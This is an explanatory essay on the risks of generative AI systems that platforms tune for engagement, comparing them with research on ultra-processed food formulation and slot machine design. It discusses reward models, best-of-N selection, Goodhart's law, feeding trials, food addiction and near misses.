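# Risks of Generative AI That Optimizes Media for Engagement

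## How generated media is optimized for engagement

Engagement optimization means adjusting a media product to increase behavior that a platform can count, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Social media companies have long done this by choosing which posts each person sees. Companies now also apply it to generative models, which produce text, images, audio and video, so that the media itself changes in response to what people click and watch. An item can hold a person's attention without benefiting them, and counts of clicks or minutes do not measure the benefit. The ultra-processed food and slot machine industries also engineered products for repeat consumption, and researchers have had much longer to study the effects of those products.

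### From choosing to making

A recommender chooses which existing items to show a user. It predicts how each person will respond to the available videos or posts and puts the most promising ones first. However good its predictions are, it can only offer what somebody has already made. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main limit of short-video platforms, because when no available video matches a user's interest, the recommender returns the closest one it has.

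Recommenders use engagement data to rank existing items, and human creators may then make more of whatever ranks well. Engineers can use the same data to directly shape the new items that a generator makes. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes the boundary between selecting items and creating them as increasingly blurred, and its examples include news headlines written to suit a reader's click history.

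The process runs as a loop:

1. The generator makes several versions of an item, for example an advertisement, a chatbot reply or a short video.
2. The platform shows them to users.
3. It records what the users do.
4. Engineers use the records to fit a reward model, which predicts how well a new item will score.
5. They retrain the generator on those predictions, or use them to select among its outputs.
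6. The platform shows the new items, and users' responses supply the data for the next round.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has built an advertising system that predicts users' interests and generates videos to match them. The system, described by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Kuaishou, encodes each existing video as two sets of codes, one for what it shows and one for its style, rhythm and atmosphere. A recommender uses a person's history to predict the codes that match their next interests. A second model turns those codes into a shot-by-shot script, and software agents turn the script into a video with sound, subtitles and effects, whereas an ordinary system would retrieve the closest existing video. Because generating a video takes far longer than predicting an interest, the platform serves the closest video it has already made and queues the new one for production.

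The training reward depends mainly on user feedback (clicks, likes, saves and purchases). Real responses are sparse and arrive late, so the engineers add responses predicted by a ranking model. The reward also penalizes videos that fall below minimum standards for quality or fit with the user's predicted interests, but it does not measure what the viewer gains from watching.

In live tests, the full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than Kuaishou's strongest existing recommender. The new codes raised revenue by 0.90% while the system was still retrieving existing videos, so nearly half of the gain did not require generated video. Cheng and colleagues report no measure of how the videos affected viewers.

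### Three ways to close the loop

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely, even on subjects that nobody tested. Meta has used past performance data to train a model that writes advertisements, and *CutAgent* (2026), a system that makes product videos for online shops, uses a predicted click rate as its reward. In a one-week test of CutAgent with 430 products and over 10 million ad impressions, the click rate was 1.12% for the untuned model and 2.14% for a version that combined several improvements. Supervised training alone, in which a model learns to imitate examples, raised the rate to 1.76%, so reinforcement learning explains only part of the increase, and probably the smaller part.

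Best-of-N selection does not change the generator. The operator generates N candidates, scores them all with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest predicted score. The generator could have produced the same output without selection, but with a large N, users usually see outputs that it would rarely produce in a single attempt. The method takes extra computing power because the operator discards all the other candidates.

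Live testing measures users' real behavior instead of predicting it. In an A/B test, a platform randomly gives users different versions and compares the results. Adaptive tests also shift traffic toward the better versions as the test runs. Live testing catches the reward model's mistakes, but some users have to see the weak versions first, and a platform can test only a limited number of versions at once.

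Companies can combine these methods. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had a language model write variations on human-written marketing emails. A second model, trained on earlier A/B tests, ranked the drafts, and the language model used the ranking to write new ones without being retrained. After a human review, 40 AI drafts and 10 human ones went out to 5.1 million recipients.

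The email that the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd of the 50 in the live test. The best email was an AI draft, which people opened 45.1% more often than the best human email. This comparison favors the AI because there were four times as many AI drafts as human ones. The top six emails were all AI drafts, but that would happen about one time in four even if the two groups were equally good. In two further campaigns, the best AI draft beat the best human email by 46.7% and 36.2%, again with more AI drafts than human ones.

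### A worked example of selection

Suppose that the predicted engagement of a generator's outputs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best of several candidates will usually lie well above the mean, and further above it the more candidates there are. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average height of the best of N draws, in standard deviations above the mean:

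m(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

If candidates' scores are normally distributed, the highest score is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values of 1.539 for 10 candidates and 2.508 for 100. Each tenfold increase in candidates raises the expected highest score by less than the one before.

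If each candidate's benefit to the user also follows a normal distribution and has correlation ρ with predicted engagement, a candidate that scores m standard deviations above the mean on predicted engagement has an expected benefit of ρ × m. The winner's expected benefit is therefore ρ × m(N). The table shows the result for two invented correlations, 0.3 and −0.2.

| Candidates | Predicted engagement of the best | Expected benefit if ρ = 0.3 | Expected benefit if ρ = −0.2 |
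|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.46 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.50 | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 | −0.65 |

The generator is the same in both columns, but choosing from more candidates (a larger N) helps the user when the correlation is positive and does more harm when it is negative.

Neither correlation is strong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which studies how a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it, defines a noise-to-signal ratio, √(1/ρ² − 1), which is about 3.2 for a correlation of 0.3. The highest-scoring of a thousand candidates is still worth almost a full standard deviation to the user. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in benefit. Someone comparing a handful of ordinary outputs would probably miss it, but heavy selection would still turn it into a sizeable loss.

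*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. It proves that, with normal distributions, optimizing the measure also advances the goal whenever the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the measure is clicks and the goal is benefit to the audience, the discrepancy is whatever else draws clicks, perhaps suspense, outrage or flattery. A negative correlation between clicks and benefit requires these other factors to vary more from one candidate to the next than benefit does, and to be stronger where benefit is lower. That condition is demanding but not absurd, since a generator that can produce endless versions of the same story might vary the suspense a great deal and the usefulness hardly at all.

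The example also assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one distribution and that the relation between engagement and benefit stays linear even at the most extreme scores. Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if a reward model's errors were simple independent noise, the true score would always rise with the predicted score, but in the paper's experiments it did not always do so. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when their language model repeatedly rewrote ad text to get a higher score from the ranking model. The average gain over the first drafts, as measured by a separate ranking model not used in the rewriting, fell from 0.355 after one round to 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three.

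Prediction error also matters, because the candidate with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. Arbuzov (2026) shows in *Decision System Engineering* that this overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If half the variance in the scores were error, the best of 100 candidates would score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its real engagement would on average be only 1.25 of those standard deviations above the mean. The table already accounts for this error, because ρ is the correlation with predicted engagement.

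A single number for benefit doesn't show how benefit varies between people or over time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably predicts what will benefit them later. Its review of earlier research suggests that chatbot companions can improve well-being for people who already have a moderate social network, but that long reliance on a chatbot for emotional support risks dependency. The correlation between what users prefer and what benefits them could therefore be positive for one user and negative for another, or change sign for the same user over a year. This position paper does not measure that correlation.

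### Heavy use, compulsive use and addiction

Labels such as "digital heroin" blur the differences between heavy use, compulsive use and addiction. Heavy use means spending a lot of time on media, such as watching three hours of video every evening, even if the person is content with that. Compulsive use continues against the person's own intentions or despite harm, even if it takes up few hours. For example, someone may mean to stop after ten minutes but fail to night after night. Addiction is a clinical term for a lasting pattern of impaired control that causes serious distress or disrupts a person's life, and diagnosing it requires assessing the individual.

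A platform's logs mostly record how much people use it. Two people with identical viewing times look the same in the logs, even if one had planned to spend the evening watching and the other had meant to go to bed. To find compulsive use, researchers have to ask people what they intended or see what happens when they try to cut down.

Psychologists also distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a person can keep reaching into a bag of chips after the chips have stopped tasting good. Clicks are closer to a measure of wanting, since a click comes before the experience. Ratings given afterwards are closer to a measure of liking, and watch time reflects both. Neither wanting nor liking is the same as benefit, because people can want and enjoy things that harm them.

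### The comparison with ultra-processed food

In his June 2024 essay *On Ultra-Processed Content*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared social media feeds to ultra-processed foods, which are industrial formulations of refined ingredients and additives. He likened books and articles to whole foods, and radio and television to moderately processed foods such as white bread and canned soup. Food manufacturers break down corn and soy and recombine the parts into snacks that are hard to stop eating. In Newport's account, recommendation algorithms similarly search a huge supply of posts, jokes and clips for combinations that are hard to resist. Creators then simplify their work to suit the algorithm. Newport advised people to feel as free to refuse such content as they do to refuse junk food. The College Fix's *TikTok's like Twinkies* reports that he has also argued, in *The New York Times*,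 for taking as strong a stance against this content as against ultra-processed food.

Newport's food analogy was about feeds of human posts, but the manufacturing part of it fits generators better, since Kuaishou's system separates videos into content and style codes and makes new videos from them. One reader objected in the comments that the amount of processing does not determine a food's nutritional value, any more than the number of edits determines the quality of a text. The objection also applies to AI. A human-made video thumbnail that won fifty A/B tests has much more in common with a snack engineered for overeating than a generated lecture that nobody tuned for clicks does. Another reader preferred the term "hyperpalatable media", which would cover some books and leave out some online videos.

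Others have since applied the food comparison to AI content. A column in The Spectator Australia, *The 'slopification' and 'enshittification' of everything* (2025), called clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora "nutritionally deficient, ultra-processed AI slop". "Slop" is the common word for low-effort, mass-produced AI content. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analyzed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" and likened the material to fast food because it is quick to consume, cheap to copy and made in volume. The comparison is the researchers' own, and none of the users they quote makes it. Many users described a loss of control. Some had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still found the videos in their feeds. Others liked the videos, and the researchers coded 68 instances of enjoyment, some of it a guilty pleasure. Since "slop"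 is an insult, a search for the word will mostly find people who already dislike the material.

Comparing generated media with social media or food can suggest mechanisms to look for and ways to measure them, but it can't show whether an effect exists or how large it is. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses social media as a guide to what researchers should measure over time in chatbots, without assuming that the effects are identical. One lesson is that every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow, which checking posts one at a time would miss. Researchers who study food can use common units, such as calories eaten and body weight. Generated media has no equivalent of the calorie, so researchers must first choose an outcome to measure, such as lost sleep, loneliness or time that people wish they had spent differently.

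## How ultra-processed food was formulated, and its effect on eating

Food companies tested recipes on consumers decades before online platforms tracked clicks, and nutrition researchers have since run randomized trials on the resulting products. Most of these trials define the products using Nova, a classification from Brazil that sorts food by how and why it is processed rather than by its nutrients. Nova has four groups: unprocessed or minimally processed foods, such as fruit and plain meat; processed culinary ingredients, such as oil and sugar; processed foods, such as cheese; and ultra-processed foods, which range from soft drinks and candy to breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

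*Nova food classification system* describes how Nova spread from Brazil's 2014 dietary guidelines to long-term studies in other countries. Those studies link high consumption of ultra-processed food to more than 30 poor health outcomes, including diabetes and depression. They can't alone show that the food causes these outcomes, because people who eat a lot of it may differ from other people in income, work and health.

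### Tuning a recipe

Adding sugar makes a drink taste better up to a certain level, and then makes it cloying. Food developers call that level the bliss point. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction*, a position paper from Italian nutrition specialists, defines it as the level of palatability that maximizes a product's appeal to consumers.

Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher trained in experimental psychology, made the search for this point systematic. He prepared many versions of a product that differed in measured steps, asked consumers to taste and rate them, and fitted a curve to the ratings. The peak of the curve gave the recipe with the highest predicted rating, even if nobody had tasted it. He also varied several ingredients together, since the best amount of sugar can depend on the amount of acid or fat. The fitted curve predicted people's ratings of a recipe,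 much as a reward model predicts their ratings of a generator's output. But a rating after a few sips measures how much people like the product, and a manufacturer also needs them to finish the bottle and buy another.

Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, describe five engineering strategies that cigarettes and ultra-processed foods share:

- **Dose.** Most cigarettes contain 1–2% nicotine by weight, because less would not satisfy a smoker and more could cause nausea. Sugar and fat allow a wider range. Sodas are about 10–12% sugar, compared with about 5% for cow's milk, and plain M&M's are about 55%. Fat sells poorly without carbohydrate, but the foods that people most often call addictive, such as chocolate, ice cream, potato chips and pizza, tend to contain plenty of both. Whole foods rarely do.
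- **Speed.** Inhaled smoke carries nicotine to the brain within seconds. Food manufacturers strip out the fiber, protein and water that slow digestion, which also makes food softer and quicker to eat. Some use enzymes to break down starch in advance, so that a puffed snack melts in the mouth.
- **Sensory appeal.** Additives adjust flavor, color and texture, and manufacturers even tune the crunch of a chip. A company can sell nearly the same chip as sour cream and onion, barbecue or hot honey.
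- **Availability.** Preservatives, portable packaging, vending machines and microwave ovens removed most of the waiting and preparation that once limited when people ate.
- **Reformulation that looks healthier.** Tobacco companies sold filtered and "light" cigarettes, and many smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply. Food companies sell "low-fat" and "sugar-free" products that can be just as hard to stop eating.

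Some flavor designers have been open about their aims. Jim Hassel of the flavor company Givaudan told the television program *60 Minutes* that a taste should not last, because "you're not going to eat more of it if it lingers". When the interviewer brought up addiction, Hassel agreed with him.

The comparison with tobacco draws on Brandt's own history of the cigarette and on a targeted rather than systematic search of the literature. It is good evidence about how companies design these products, but only experiments can show that the designs make people eat more.

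### Hyper-palatable food and the tobacco companies

Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, developed a definition of hyper-palatable food that researchers can apply using only nutrition data. *Hyperpalatable Foods Consumption in a Representative Sample of the General Population* lists her three pairs of thresholds. A food is hyper-palatable under this definition if it meets both thresholds in any row.

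| Combination | First threshold | Second threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, leaving out sugar and fiber | At least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers, popcorn |

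A cookie that gets 40% of its calories from fat and 25% from sugar therefore counts as hyper-palatable. An avocado does not, because it has a lot of fat but very little sugar or sodium. The definition does not cover drinks.

Fazzino derived the thresholds from foods that earlier researchers had described as highly palatable. According to *Are All Ultra-Processed Foods Created Equal?*, the thresholds capture 70 of the 75 foods in that literature and exclude most fresh, minimally processed foods. This shows that the definition matches expert opinion, but not that the foods cause overeating. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* calls the concept circular because it defines these foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating, then explains the overeating by their palatability. The paper also raises the question of why home cooking with the same nutrients would not have the same effect.

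Many foods that are not ultra-processed meet the thresholds for hyper-palatability. *Nutrients or processing?* analyzed 2,665 items from a British diet survey and found that 46.8% were hyper-palatable. About a fifth of those were not ultra-processed.

In a 2023 paper in *Addiction*, Fazzino and her colleagues also applied the definition to brands that tobacco companies had owned. Philip Morris had bought General Foods and Kraft, and R.J. Reynolds had merged with Nabisco. The two tobacco companies were among the leading makers of ultra-processed food from the 1980s to the mid-2000s. The paper reported that between 1988 and 2001, foods from these brands were 29% more likely than other foods to meet the fat-and-sodium definition and 80% more likely to meet the carbohydrate-and-sodium one. By 2018, foods that met the definition were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.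 The difference does not prove that the tobacco companies changed the recipes, since they may have bought brands that were already salty.

### What the feeding trials measured

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports the first randomized trial of an ultra-processed diet, run at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Twenty adults lived in a research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The two menus offered similar amounts of calories, fat, carbohydrate, sodium and fiber. Participants were served about twice the calories they needed and ate as much or as little as they wanted.

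Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, with a standard error of 106. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed. On average, participants gained 0.9 kg during their two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg during their two weeks on the unprocessed one. Part of the 508 kcal difference therefore comes from people eating less than they needed on the unprocessed diet. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the same data, emphasizes this part of the result. Intake on the ultra-processed diet also fell gradually over the two weeks, so the trial can't show how large the difference would be after several months.

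*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) reviews a smaller Japanese trial that found a larger effect. Nine men ate about 813 kcal more per day during a week of ultra-processed food than during a week without it. However, the planned ultra-processed menus contained 43 grams of fiber, compared with 77 grams in the other menus, and fiber makes people chew more and feel fuller.

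The UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), tested whether processing still matters when a diet follows official advice. The researchers recruited 55 adults in England with overweight or obesity, 50 of them women, who normally got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They delivered free meals to participants' homes for eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one. Both diets followed the UK's healthy eating guide, and participants could eat as much as they liked.

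Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed diet. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.14 to 1.87 percentage points, so the true difference could be very small. The order of the diets also affected the result. When the researchers compared only the first diet each person received, the difference rose to 1.86 points.

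People reported that their control over cravings improved more on the minimally processed diet, even though they rated its flavors lower. That fits the distinction between wanting and liking, but both measures are self-reports from people who could see which food they were eating.

Louie points out that commentary on UPDATE has often left out the results that favored the ultra-processed diet. Ten people (18%) withdrew during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed diet. LDL cholesterol, the kind linked to heart disease, also fell more on the ultra-processed diet. Louie rightly objects to the phrase "excess consumption" for a trial in which both diets led to weight loss. In UPDATE, people lost less weight on the ultra-processed diet, and the NIH trial is better evidence that such a diet can make people gain weight.

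### Which features of the food matter

Energy density, or calories per gram, is the best-supported explanation. A 500-gram meal provides 500 kcal at 1 kcal per gram and 1,000 kcal at 2 kcal per gram. The menus in the 2019 trial had equal energy density only when the calculation included the drinks with dissolved fiber that came with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to make people feel full, and without them the ultra-processed food was about 85% more energy-dense than the food on the other menu.

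Hall then designed a second NIH trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyper-palatability. Participants spent a week on each of four diets with similar amounts of fat, carbohydrate, protein, sugar, sodium and fiber. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results for 18 of the 36 planned participants. The table shows the make-up of the meals and the approximate extra intake on each ultra-processed diet.

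| Diet | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Extra intake over the minimally processed diet (kcal/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both features | 55% | 1.01 | 170 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 56% | 1.90 | 800 |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense and hyper-palatable | 74% | 1.95 | 1,000 |

Raising the energy density of the ultra-processed diet increased intake by about 630 kcal a day. Including more hyper-palatable food increased it by about another 200 kcal, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial may understate the effect of hyper-palatability, because even the diets labeled "low" in hyper-palatable food got more than half their calories from it.

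The remaining difference of 170 kcal between the minimally processed diet and the mildest ultra-processed one was not statistically significant either, but a trial of 18 people could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Hall told Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action* that additives did not seem very important for overeating, because the mildest ultra-processed diet still contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. He added that the trial had not tested additives directly.

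Experiments also support eating rate as an explanation. In the 2019 trial, people ate about 7 grams a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet, and those whose pace increased most tended to have the largest increase in calories. That correlation could have other causes, so later trials varied the texture of the food while keeping nearly all of it ultra-processed. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two weeks of quickly eaten foods with two weeks of slowly eaten ones, with about 95% of calories from ultra-processed food in both. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, found that people ate less when the texture slowed them down and did not make up for it later.

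Eating speed can't be the whole explanation, however. The interim results of the four-diet trial showed no significant difference in eating rate between diets that differed by as much as 1,000 kcal a day.

The evidence that pleasure is the cause is weaker. Participants in both NIH trials rated the diets as similarly pleasant, even though they ate far more of some than of others. These ratings count against palatability as the main explanation, though Louie lists it among the uncontrolled differences in the 2019 trial. A single score for a meal could still miss changes in pleasure during the meal, such as intense pleasure at the first bite that fades quickly.

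The trials do not separate the effects of several other differences between the diets. The ultra-processed diet in the 2019 trial had slightly less protein, and Hall and colleagues calculated that at most about half of the gap in intake could be explained by people eating extra food to reach their usual protein intake. Louie finds larger nutritional differences in a Danish trial of 43 young men, who gained more weight on ultra-processed food than on unprocessed food. The ultra-processed diet in that trial had about twice as much saturated fat per calorie, twenty times as much added sugar and a quarter of the fiber. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* counts nine published trials but does not pool their results, partly because many were short, lost a lot of participants or controlled palatability poorly.

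A trial reported in November 2026 came closer to isolating the effect of processing. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin* (Dolan, 2026) describes how adults ate two meals that matched on a dozen nutritional measures and produced substantially more insulin after the ultra-processed one. Processing can therefore affect the body in ways that a nutrition label does not capture. But a rise in insulin after one meal is not the same as eating more, so it doesn't establish what caused the extra intake in the longer trials.

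Researchers also disagree about which differences between diets a trial should remove. Louie wants future trials to equalize energy density, fiber and other nutrients, so that any remaining effect must come from processing. *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* objects that companies make food soft and energy-dense because it sells, and that the products may cause harm through these features. Equalizing the diets tests whether processing matters apart from nutrients and texture, while leaving them as they are tests what happens when people eat the products that companies actually sell. The comparison of separate features is more useful than either to a company trying to make a less harmful snack, because it indicates what to change.

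### The dispute over food addiction

Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that Gearhardt and Brownell helped develop in 2009. The current version adapts the eleven symptoms that psychiatrists use to diagnose substance use disorders, including craving, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite harm. A person meets the definition if they have at least two symptoms and significant distress or impairment. In a 2023 analysis in *The BMJ*, Gearhardt and her colleagues reported a prevalence of 14% in adults and 12% in children.

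The scale identifies people who report compulsive eating. The Milbank Quarterly's *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026) quotes a research participant with type 2 diabetes who would finish a dozen donuts alone despite knowing they could be deadly. But a questionnaire can't establish that the donuts caused the compulsion. Strict dieting, distress or an eating disorder could produce many of the same answers, and the scale is based on the assumption that criteria written for drugs also suit food.

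One argument for calling the food itself addictive concerns dopamine, a brain chemical involved in wanting and learning from rewards. Gearhardt and colleagues write that nicotine raises dopamine in animals by roughly 150–250%, that sugar has a comparable effect, and that fat and carbohydrate together can raise it by 300%. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Cell Metabolism* in 2025) found no significant average increase in dopamine in people after they drank an ultra-processed milkshake. Responses varied widely between individuals and had no significant relation to body fat.

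The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a milkshake typically acts on the brain like a drug. But brain scans can miss small changes, and an average can hide a strong response in a minority, so the response may not be zero. *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), an earlier pilot study, did detect dopamine release after a milkshake, both in people of healthy weight and in patients with severe obesity. Neither study establishes whether people who eat compulsively respond differently from everyone else.

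Critics have also argued that ultra-processed food does not produce clear signs of withdrawal and tolerance. In *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) reply that addiction requires neither. For decades experts classed nicotine and cocaine as merely "habituating" because the drugs did not fit a definition based on opioids. In 1988 the US Surgeon General called cigarettes addictive without requiring marked withdrawal or tolerance.

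The reply also argues that the 2019 feeding trial can't rule out addiction, because Hall and colleagues did not select people who eat compulsively or design the trial to detect withdrawal. The same limitation applies to any average over a broad group of milkshake drinkers. These defenses are reasonable, but they leave the claim hard to test unless its supporters specify a result that would count against it. A useful experiment would compare people with high and low scores on the Yale scale, measuring craving and withdrawal as they stop eating these foods. Gearhardt discloses that she has advised law firms on ultra-processed food, sometimes for pay, so the outcome of the dispute also matters in court.

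Hall and colleagues randomly assigned diets, weighed the food and the people, and found that people ate more on the ultra-processed diet. This finding does not depend on whether anyone in the trial was addicted. Researchers could study generated media in the same way, by randomly assigning people to versions that are or are not tuned for engagement, then recording how long they use them and how well they sleep.

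## How slot machines are designed, and the harm they do

Evidence about slot machines comes from patents and design documents, short experiments with small sums, interviews with players and designers, and surveys of gambling problems. These sources explain in detail how the machines work, but provide much less information about how often they cause lasting harm. Researchers can't study the machines the way Hall and colleagues studied food, because no ethics committee would let them assign people to gamble away their own money for two weeks.

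### From the button to the result

A modern slot machine determines the result of a spin before the reels stop:

1. The player presses a button. A random number generator, a program that constantly runs through a long sequence of numbers, supplies the number it has reached at that instant.
2. The machine looks up the symbols that correspond to the number.
3. The reels, or pictures of reels on a screen, stop at those symbols.
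4. The machine pays whatever its pay table lists for that combination.

*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports that a slot machine's random number generator runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 per second. Neither practice nor a run of losses makes a win more likely.

In *Digital Gambling* (2005), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll traces the slot machine's basic design to three-reel mechanical machines of the 1890s. Manufacturers added an automatic coin payout in 1963, screens and buttons in the 1970s, and microprocessors in the 1980s. On the older mechanical machines, the physical reels set the odds. Three reels with 20 stops each have 8,000 combinations, so even the rarest one comes up once in 8,000 spins on average. That limited the size of the jackpot an operator could afford. More or bigger reels would have allowed larger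 jackpots, but players thought big machines gave them a worse chance.

The inventor Inge Telnaes removed this limit with the virtual reel, which he patented in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* (1984). A virtual reel is a list in the machine's memory that is longer than the physical reel. A random number generator picks a position from the list, and the physical reel only displays the result. In the patent's example, a physical reel has 22 stops, including two cherries, and its virtual reel has 44 positions, three of which lead to a cherry. A player who counts the symbols would put the chance of a cherry at 2 in 22, or 9.1%, but the real chance is 3 in 44, or 6.8%.

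The gap grows when several reels have to match. With three such reels, the chance of three cherries appears to be 1 in 1,331 but is actually 1 in 3,155. For a jackpot symbol with one position on each reel, the chance appears to be 1 in 10,648 but is actually 1 in 85,184. Telnaes wrote that it was important to make a machine that is "perceived to present greater chances of payoff ...", within legal limits.

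Virtual reels also let a designer control how often a reel stops next to the jackpot symbol. Suppose the jackpot has one of the 44 virtual positions, and the stops just above and below it have five each. The reel will stop next to the jackpot ten times as often as on it. If every stop were equally likely, it would do so only twice as often.

### What an hour of play costs

Return to player is the share of all stakes that a machine pays back over the long run. Telnaes put the operator's share at between 2.7% and 15%, which means a return to player of 85% to 97.3%. The average cost of playing without a break is:

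loss per hour = stake × spins per hour × (1 − return to player)

A player who spins once every 3 seconds makes 1,200 spins an hour. With a £1 stake and a 90% return, the player bets £1,200 in that hour and loses £120 on average. Halving the speed to one spin every 6 seconds would cut the average loss to £60. Halving the operator's share at the original speed, by raising the return to 95%, would have the same effect.

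A 90% return applies to every stake, including winnings that the player bets again, so someone who brings £100 can lose much more than £10. Someone who keeps betting until the £100 is gone will have staked about £1,000 on average. Each bet has a price, but the player can't know in advance what the whole session will cost. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, count this uncertainty among the ways in which gambling differs from ordinary products.

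### From big wins to time on the machine

Telnaes wrote his patent for a market that demanded ever larger jackpots. Schüll, who according to Princeton University Press spent fifteen years on field research in Las Vegas, found an industry that aimed instead to give gamblers more time at the machine. Her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) describes a convention panel at which industry representatives discussed gamblers' desire for "time-on-device". One game developer said that players of the newer products "can really get into that zone". Michigan Public (2026), which interviewed Schüll about similar features in children's apps, dates the casino industry's change in design to the 1980s and 1990s.

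Operators make more money when people play for longer, because they earn a percentage of every stake. A customer who makes small bets for five hours can bring in more money than one who bets heavily for ten minutes. Frequent small payouts help keep people playing by making their money last longer, without changing the percentage that the operator keeps.

Many of the players Schüll interviewed wanted time at the machine more than money. One of them, Mollie, told her that winning had been exciting at first, but that she now put any winnings straight back into the machine. In Schüll's book, Mollie says she plays "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". She had come to understand the odds better and had also become "less able to stop". Another player, Patsy, discovered video poker on trips to the grocery store in the 1980s. She told Schüll, in *Gambled Away*, that she would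 lose the food money within twenty minutes and "just zone into the screen and disappear". Ten years later she was playing before work, at lunch, on every break and after work.

These accounts show that people can keep gambling after they have stopped expecting to profit or caring much about winning. Better information about the odds would have done little for Mollie. But Schüll's interviews can't show how common Mollie's experience is, because heavy players in Las Vegas are not typical gamblers. What designers say about their aims also does not prove that their designs work. Experimenters have tested several of the features separately.

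### Near misses

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. A basketball shot that hits the rim helps the player improve the next one, but a near miss on a slot machine gives the player no useful information, because the next spin is as likely to lose as after any other result. Pisklak and colleagues raise the possibility that near misses exploit learning processes that evolved for tasks where practice does help.

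In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues tested near misses with a two-reel game. A picture was chosen on the left reel, and the player won 50p if the right reel stopped on the same picture. Of every six spins, one was a win, two were near misses, in which the right reel stopped one place away from the matching picture, and three were full misses.

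Forty volunteers rated near misses as less pleasant than full misses, but felt a stronger desire to keep playing after near misses. This desire increased only when the volunteers, rather than the computer, had chosen the picture. The increase came mostly from spins in which the picture passed through the winning line and stopped just beyond it. Brain scans of 15 other people showed that near misses activated some of the same reward areas as wins.

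Later experiments replicated the finding that near misses make people want to keep playing, but not the finding that people don't like them. *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) reports four experiments with 148 to 172 people each, with hypotheses registered in advance. Near misses made people want to continue, start the next spin sooner and bet more on it. But in one experiment, participants rated near misses as more pleasant than full misses, and a close repeat of that experiment gave the same result.

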